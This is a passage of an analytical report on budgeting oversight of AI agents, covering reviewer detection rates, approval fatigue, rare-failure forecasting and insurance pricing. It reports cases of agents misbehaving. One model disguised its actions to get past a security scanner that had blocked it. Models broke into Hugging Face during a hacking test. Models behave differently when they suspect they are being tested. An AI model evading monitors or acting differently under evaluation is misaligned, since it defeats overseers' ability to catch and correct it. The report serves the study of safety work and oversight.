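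A record of agent incidents should count the loss that an action could have caused, even if it caused none. For example, in one failure that OpenAI rated as low-severity, an agent issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop on a machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. Recording only the small harm that resulted would understate the tail.

### Harm from a sequence of permitted steps

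The calculations so far assume that an organisation can review and price each action separately. OpenAI argues that this no longer works for agents that run for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. In one of its examples, a security scanner blocked a model's attempt to access other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised what it was doing so that no single item contained what the scanner was looking for, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

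The same problem can arise without ill intent. Suppose payments above $2,000 need approval and an agent makes 50 payments of $1,900 to a supplier it has misidentified. It loses $95,000 without triggering a review.

If much of the harm arises in this way, an organisation will overestimate its detection rate. In the running example, a $20,000 round of class B review prevents $300,000 of expected loss. Suppose half of the expected loss comes from sequences in which every action looks correct on its own. Reviewers would then catch half of the remaining errors and prevent only $150,000. The review would still be worth its cost, but further rounds would not reduce the $300,000 of expected loss from those sequences.

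The break-even rule also works for whole sessions, although human review then becomes much more expensive. Suppose the fleet's million actions fall into 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each. If reviewing every session catches half of the harmful sequences, it prevents $150,000 in losses a year, or $15 per session. A person who took ten minutes over each session would cost $20, more than the loss the review prevents. An automated monitor with the same detection rate would be worthwhile at $1 per session, or $10,000 in total.

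OpenAI chose an automated monitor of this kind, which follows the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user. The company tested it by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. But the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, and OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these kinds of failure, so the test gives little indication of how they would handle a new kind.

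Many harmful sequences still pass through one action that an organisation can control. The Binance attackers spent five months reaching the service that authorised transfers, and a limit there would have worked whatever route they took. For repeated small payments, a running total can serve the same purpose, as with the shared ledger described earlier. Confidential information that leaks in fragments is harder to handle, because there may be no single decisive step and no obvious quantity to add up, so session monitoring is most valuable for these leaks. It would have helped PocketOS little, because the deletion took nine seconds. An organisation that monitors whole sessions therefore still needs separate controls on individual irreversible actions.

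## How well reviewers catch rare dangerous actions

Most calculations so far have assumed that reviewers catch half of the errors they examine. A round of review costs the same however many errors it catches, so a lower detection rate means fewer errors caught for the same money. The table shows the effect of one $20,000 round of class B review in the running example at several detection rates. The rates of 5%, 13.6% and 89% come from an experiment by Anthropic.

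| Detection rate | Expected loss prevented per year | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $30,000 | $20.6 million |
| 13.6% | $82,000 | $19.0 million |
| 50% | $300,000 | $12.1 million |
| 89% | $534,000 | $3.4 million |

Under the break-even rule, the review is worth its cost even at 5%, but at that rate it barely changes the largest losses.

There is reason to expect reviewers to catch only a small share of the errors that matter most, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. A reviewer who sees only class B actions meets one error in every 1,000. If the reviewer instead checks 100,000 actions a year, sampled at random from the whole fleet, they meet about one class B error a year.

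### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

For an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one routine permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the prompt's text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

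The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

The testers would have added little to the automated check. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. That is 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked, which suggests that people and the check tend to miss the same commands. As noted earlier, such overlap makes repeated review less effective.

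The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on a real project. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous and, at one per session, probably far more frequent than class B errors would be. Each tester saw only one such command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

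Anthropic also makes the product that did well. The 89% result would mean little if the check also blocked many harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

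Even so, developers would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the automated check. The result also fits the lower share of serious harm that Anthropic found in flagged auto mode sessions. This result is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss most dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of the exact share they miss.

The automated check does much worse when it is unclear what the user has allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of such cases, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

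Automated checks can catch many more unauthorised actions when they are told what the user has authorised. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checks in three coding products on recorded actions. The checks missed between 67% and 92% of unauthorised actions. Explicitly stating what the user had authorised cut this to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The samples were small (24 to 84 unauthorised actions per product). Switching to a stronger model did not reduce misses for two of the three products, so an organisation may gain more from writing down what each agent may do than from using a stronger model to check it.

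### What approval rates reveal

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of class B actions, because 99.9% of them are correct. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading, but the approval rate isn't enough to establish this.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they seldom have a similar reason to refuse a single command. The higher rejection rate for plans therefore suggests that people engage more with plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

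Changes in the same reviewers over time are more informative. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell by half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved, in which case less scrutiny would have been reasonable.

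Some users stop reviewing actions. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user approval contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often approval works.

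### Rare targets in visual search

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the first visual search experiment on this effect in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

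| Searchers | Misses when targets were common | Misses when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in Wolfe's experiment | 7% (in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Radiologists reading mammograms | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |
| Players of a baggage-screening game | 8% (in more than 1%) | 73% (in less than 0.15%) |

The radiologists' figures come from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, Evans and colleagues slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, and seven were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues argue that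 motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The game is the closest match to class B in rarity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If reviewers missed 73% of class B errors, a round of review would prevent $162,000 of expected loss instead of $300,000.

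Rarity seems to change how willing people are to report a target more than how well they can recognise one. Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory. If H is the share of targets that people report and F is the share of harmless images that they wrongly report, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people distinguish targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant they are to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets made people much more reluctant to report a target but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Professionals showed the effect as much as novices did. Smaller studies found larger effects, a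 possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than this average.

Some reluctance is sensible when targets are rare, but the right amount also depends on what a miss costs. To minimise the total cost, a reviewer should refuse an action when the evidence is more than k times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action, where

k = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong refusal ÷ cost of a missed error)

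and p is the share of actions that are errors. If a wrong refusal costs $100, k is about 200 for class A and only 1.7 for class B, because the $60,000 average loss almost cancels out the rarity. A reviewer who responded to rarity alone would use a k of 999 for class B and let through many actions that deserved refusal.

The results of these experiments may not apply directly to reviewing agents' actions. Finding a tumour or a gun mainly requires noticing it, but a reviewer can read every word of a command and still not know that it will delete the backups.

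### What helps reviewers find rare errors

Many attempts to help people catch rare targets have failed, including making them wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Studies disagree about whether adding a second searcher helps. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity still had the stronger influence.

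Planting known targets has worked better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the task or grouped in the middle, helped the students find more real targets without a significant increase in false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the real one. Airports already use a similar method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

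Some of the evidence is unfavourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Planted errors would be worthwhile for class B even if they only measured the detection rate. Suppose the organisation adds 100 fake errors a year to the 10,000 class B actions and uses software to stop them from running. At $2 a review, they cost $200 to check, plus the work of inventing them. If reviewers catch half, the organisation knows with 95% confidence that the detection rate for such errors is between about 40% and 60%, though this covers only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of. The ten real errors a year are too few to give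 an estimate this precise, and some of the missed ones may not come to light for months. The fake errors would also raise the share of errors in the queue from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

Letting reviewers correct their decisions may also help. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses by people who had seen the target, and that people caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. An organisation could copy this by holding each approved irreversible action for a minute so that the reviewer can cancel it. The delay would help with accidental approvals but not with commands that the reviewer misunderstood.

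### A simulated reviewer who tires

In the simulation by Turan that the first section mentioned, a reviewer who has already done ℓ reviews catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The capacity C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

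An automated guard scores 125 actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. Sending too few lets dangerous actions through unseen, while sending too many tires the reviewer. At a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy sends 64% of the actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sends every action. At a capacity of 50, the safest policy sends 72% of the actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the guard sends every action.

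The fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, so the simulation can't show which level is safest for a real team. About two-thirds of the actions in the set were also dangerous, whereas dangerous actions are rare in class B. Results from Anthropic's testers give some support for a decline, but those testers started out catching 17% of dangerous actions, not 100%, so fatigue could lower their catch rate by less.

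Sending reviewers fewer requests does not guarantee better decisions. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who set rules in advance saw 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for those asked to review every action, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked.

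In Yan's study, people who approved each action did at least as well as an automated check. The study differed from Anthropic's in its tasks, its checks, and how rare the problem was. Excessive actions made up 39% of those in Yan's study, and nobody had to answer more than 18 prompts.

### What a reviewer needs besides attention

An alert reviewer can still lack the information to judge an action. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. They conclude that effective oversight requires knowledge of what the agent can and can't do, a sufficient view of its actions, control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. In their view, developers tend to provide the ability to intervene, for example through a pause button, but neglect knowledge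 of the agent's abilities and a sufficient view of its actions.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the results for each fly and then for the group, but it used the results from just one fly. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent initially passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

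Such an examination takes far longer than the one-minute review in the running example. Passi and Singh cite a separate case in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. At the running example's rate, that would cost $60, as much as a perfect review of an average class B action is worth. Reviewers therefore need a short account of what an action will change, such as which records a deletion will remove and whether a backup exists.

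Passi and Singh also recommend that organisations give reviewers time, training, relevant expertise and the authority to stop an agent. Their fieldwork gives no detection rates, so it can't show how much each of these would help. It suggests that reviewers may miss dangerous actions because their job is badly designed, in which case replacing them would change little.

### When routine reviews make oversight worse

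In an earlier calculation, one reviewer had time for 100,000 one-minute reviews a year and checked all 10,000 class B actions, then 90,000 from class A. If the detection rate stays at 50%, the class A reviews prevent an extra $22,500 of loss. But if they lower the detection rate for class B by more than 3.75 percentage points, they cause more loss than they prevent. Among Anthropic's testers, the detection rate fell by 12 points.

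Class A errors would make errors more common in the combined queue, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest this may not keep the reviewer alert to rare dangerous actions, because practice on one kind of target did little to improve detection of another. A reviewer who finds several wrong $50 payments a day may become very good at finding those without getting much better at catching a dangerous action.

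The same working year would allow ten minutes for each class B action. If the longer review raised the detection rate by more than 3.75 percentage points, it would prevent more loss than the class A reviews, even if those caused no fatigue. An automated check could handle class A, provided it is cheap enough. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

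Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although the testers in its experiment added only six catches to the automated check's 937. Those testers were answering a long run of mostly routine prompts. Someone who sees a few important requests a day, with time to investigate each, may do much better. An organisation can test this by planting errors in that person's queue.

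## Whether tests can forecast an agent's worst failures

An organisation can test an agent in a simulated environment, where a deletion does no harm, before giving it real work. It can repeat the tests for every new model instead of waiting years for class B losses to accumulate. However, the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test. Developers try a model on thousands or perhaps millions of inputs, and its users may then send it billions. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent at that scale.

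### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an agent handles 10,000 simulated class B actions without an error, its error rate is probably below 0.03%, or about three errors a year in the running example. That would be clearly better than the 0.1% assumed there.

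The same record is weak evidence about the largest losses. In the example, only about four class B actions in a million lose more than $1 million, so there is a 96% chance that 10,000 tests would include none of them. To show that the rate is no higher than that, the organisation would need about 750,000 tests without such a loss, which is as many class B actions as its fleet takes in 75 years.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero in testing can't show whether an output's probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20. At a billion requests a day, a failure with the first probability would happen about once every ten days, while one with the second would practically never happen.

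### Extending a line from near-failures

A pass/fail record doesn't show how close a model came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request ten times out of ten might still comply once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close models come to failing and use this to forecast failures that no test has produced.

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour.
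2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. With 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 exceeds the highest score, one in 500 exceeds the second highest, and so on.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of one in n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

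For example, suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, so one query in 10,000 would have at least about a 0.2% chance and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no failure, but the forecast for a deployment of 100,000 includes a query that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

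The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Using it assumes that the scores have a thin, exponential tail (shape parameter ξ = 0).

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and made forecasts for much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a lognormal model to all the scores rather than only the highest ones. The table gives the average errors as factors, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

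| What they forecast | Line through the highest scores | Lognormal model of all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any one query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment (from 1,000 tests) | 20 | 320 |

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. If the average error, a factor of 50, covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of those misses probably matter little in practice because the probabilities were tiny. In absolute terms, the average error was less than two percentage points. Low forecasts create false confidence, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the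 lognormal model.

The method did less well on a question closer to agents' behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave a model various standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown. When the harmful choice had not yet been the more likely one in any test, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the lognormal model's 0.18. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

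Extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000 is about as long an extrapolation as the one banks made from 15 years of losses to a 1-in-1,000-year loss. Unlike the banks, researchers can check their forecast, by running the 90,000 queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst risk among unseen queries, but this was an easier check. The unseen set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and both came from a random split of 25 paraphrases each of 309 requests, so versions of most requests probably appeared in both.

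### Making failures common on purpose

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester chooses inputs that are likely to cause failures, then corrects for having chosen them. If an input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) = average over all tests of [p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, otherwise 0]

Suppose one request in a million is an ambiguous instruction to delete files, and the agent mishandles 10% of these. It then fails on one request in 10 million, so 10,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly find no failures. If half of the tests use such requests, about 500 fail. Each failure is then weighted by the requests' real frequency divided by their share of the tests, which is two in a million. Adding up the weighted failures and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct estimate of one in 10 million.

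Wu and Hilton compared this method with extrapolation from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They used three very small language models and estimated how often random text would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment next. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found that extrapolating from activations mainly overestimates the probability of rare events.

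These were single words from toy models, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people worry about involve long chains of output or interaction with the outside world. Importance sampling also depends on the tester finding the dangerous inputs. If nobody thinks of ambiguous deletion requests, the estimate leaves them out. The tester must also know how common these inputs are in real use, since a tenfold error in that figure produces a tenfold error in the estimate.

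*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous even in a test. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum also analysed the errors of the straight-line forecast. When the test set is large, the forecast minus the actual highest score in deployment is approximately

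error ≈ T + C − G

T is noise from which inputs happen to end up in the test and in deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor. With ten points and the usual way of assigning rarities, T makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why about two-thirds of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high.

C comes from curvature in the tail. The line is too high if the scores level off as inputs become rarer, and too low if they climb faster than it does.

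G appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the test lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, so the forecast is too low, sometimes by a very large amount. In one experiment, especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of inputs. A test of 44 inputs would miss them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 inputs would include at least one about 94% of the time.

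To test natural inputs, the researchers used real messages to a chatbot, all marked as toxic in a public dataset. They scored each message by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a forecast from 250 messages was about 60 times too low for a set only eight times as big.

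This result is less favourable than Jones and colleagues', probably because real messages are more varied. In the earlier experiments, one model wrote all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction. If an organisation's own staff write all the tests for its agents, the test scores could likewise fit a line closely even though many requests in deployment are ones that nobody on the team would have written.

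### Changing the model instead of the forecast

If a test leaves out a kind of input, a better forecasting method can't make up for it. Suppose two agents behave identically on every common request, but one of them deletes the backups when a request is in an unusual format. If the test contains only common requests, any method will give both agents the same forecast, which will be wrong for at least one of them. Training can make the agent that deletes backups behave more like the other, so that the same forecast is right for both.

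Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could also become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In an early version of the method without safeguards, the highest probability of a leaked password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version blocks any adjustment that works by raising an input's risk score.

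They tried it in two constructed settings where the original forecast was usually too low. In one, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Their training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making the error itself roughly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecast each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the other setting, an agent crossed a grid with rare traps, and the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, making the error itself roughly four times smaller. Training that agent just to perform better did about as well, with a factor of 15, but the new method was clearly ahead when the statistical correction was added to both (52 against 26).

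On the toxic messages, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version barely changed the model and cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2, but the forecast got worse for 7 of the 40 held-out sets of messages.

The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input it had trained on. The training therefore helps with risky kinds of input that are too rare for a small test but present in a large training set, and it offers no assurance about kinds that are in neither. The training requires access to the model's parameters, which most organisations that rent a model from an AI company don't have.

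### From a failure probability to a budget

These forecasts give the probability of a failure, or a score for how close an input comes to one, but an oversight budget also depends on how much damage each failure would do. The forecasts would rank a request with a 10% chance of making the agent overwrite a scratch file above one with a 0.1% chance of making it delete the backups. If the backups are worth $50 million, the second request has an expected loss of $50,000 and the first almost none.

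A rough forecast of how often an agent errs can be enough to decide whether to review its actions. If tests put class B's error rate at 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate, a $2 review would still appear to prevent $3 of loss per action, so the organisation would correctly pay for it. But if the error rate could be ten times higher or lower than 0.1%, the 1-in-1,000-year loss could be anywhere from about $3 million to $146 million, even if α is known to be 1.2.

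An organisation could try scoring each test by the money the agent would have lost, and fit a tail to those amounts. Schwarzer and Niekum's grid experiment comes closest, since it scored the agent by how far its result fell short of the best possible one. However, a small grid limits how badly an agent can do, and the tester decides how much a simulated deletion costs. The tail index from such a test would therefore partly reflect the tester's assumptions.

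Forecasts may be more useful for comparing options than for producing absolute figures. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more effective attack with the same amount of computing. They chose correctly 63% of the time overall, and 79% when the two results differed by more than a hundredfold. An organisation could run the same tests on an agent with two sets of permissions and see which set brings it closer to serious failures.

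### Models that suspect a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, and models now often suspect that they are being tested. Monitoring agents in real use could catch some of the failures that tests miss, but that is becoming harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

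A model's belief that it is being tested matters for a forecast only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and linked such a belief to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

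The available experiments conflict on whether agents fail more or less often in real use than in tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment using a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If an agent failed five times as often in real use as in tests, the upper bound on its failure rate after n clean tests would be 15/n instead of 3/n, and 10,000 clean tests would be consistent with 15 class B errors a year.

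Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. All six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose improved its results, and telling it a false purpose worsened them. This effect may partly explain why the two findings differ, because the line in peralice's experiment also revealed what the benchmark measured. A fixed safety margin can't correct for such a bias, because the direction of the bias depends on what the model infers about each test.

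Wu and Hilton discuss the worst case, in which a model looks for signs of a test and behaves well only when it finds them. Every real request is then a kind of input missing from the tests, so no number of tests that the model can recognise would reveal the problem.

Tests built from real work are harder for models to recognise as tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. The models suspected a test about as rarely as in normal use. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed substantially, the method predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulation did not fully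 match the real system.

The method is not meant for the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of traffic, or 30 cases in a million, and they still rely on traditional tests for rarer failures. Class B errors above $1 million fall below that threshold, occurring in about four actions in a million. Simulating an agent's tools is also difficult.

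Before letting a new model act, an organisation could still have it replay a year's 10,000 class B actions in a copy of the organisation's systems. If the new model were as error-prone as the old one, the replay would produce about ten errors, providing a year's evidence about frequency in perhaps a few days. Collecting 50 losses would take about five such replays, each with different actions, and even 50 losses left the 1-in-1,000-year loss uncertain by a factor of 100.

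## How insurers and reserve schemes price agents' actions

An insurer must price rare losses before it has enough data to estimate them, and it loses money if the price is too low. This gives it a stronger reason to be accurate than a company has when judging its own agents, so what insurers charge for and what they refuse to cover is evidence about the tail. Nuclear insurance is an encouraging precedent. According to Trout and colleagues, early nuclear insurers expected one serious incident in about 400 years of reactor operation, compared with one in 20,000 years in a government report. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude.

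Most insurers have not yet made such a judgement about AI agents. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to agents came from older policies that don't mention AI or charge for it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters in the Lloyd's insurance market thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

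Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They have an interest in showing that the risk is serious and that insurers can manage it.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger worst cases

Trout's company compared the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages four series: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. Its usage index averages user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. Incidents grew about 3.8-fold and use about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any single series still gave a fall of 69% to 89%.

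The index is a weak measure of harm from agents. It has only three yearly points, some series lack 2023 data, and most of it concerns consumer chatbots. It also mixes harms that happened with harms that companies prevented, for example by banning an account. Press reports may miss a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. The only comparison within one company is much less favourable. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. Harm per message could have fallen further if OpenAI also became better at detecting it.

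Total risk can rise even if the 80% fall in the error rate is real. If the organisation in the running example ran 19 times as many class B actions at an 80% lower error rate, it would have about 38 errors a year instead of 10. Its 1-in-1,000-year loss would triple, to about $65 million.

Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in Google's AI search results, which the company blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. Families were also bringing wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

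The largest loss is expected to grow as incidents become more common. With 3.8 times as many incidents and an unchanged tail index of 1.2, it would typically be three times as big. The rise from an airfare to tens of millions is far greater than that, but these are selected cases, and the later amounts are plaintiffs' claims. The cases also involve what a chatbot or search engine told people, so they provide little evidence about payments or deletions by agents.

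### What an insurer would charge

Insurers usually start with low limits and expand cover as claims accumulate. This works badly for agents because the claims go out of date. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and lawsuits often take longer. The length of task that agents can complete alone was doubling about every four months, according to measurements Trout and colleagues cite. At that rate, a year-old claim concerns an agent that could handle tasks only about an eighth as long as today's agents can.

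They propose to price from tests of the current system instead:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The insurer estimates severity from past incidents, including similar ones without AI, and from attempts to make the agent fail as badly as possible. It estimates probability from tests under normal working conditions. For exposure, it would ideally measure actual use, such as the number of calls to the model, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much its agents do. The next two factors adjust for safeguards and the type of business, and the last adds a charge for losses that could affect many clients at once.

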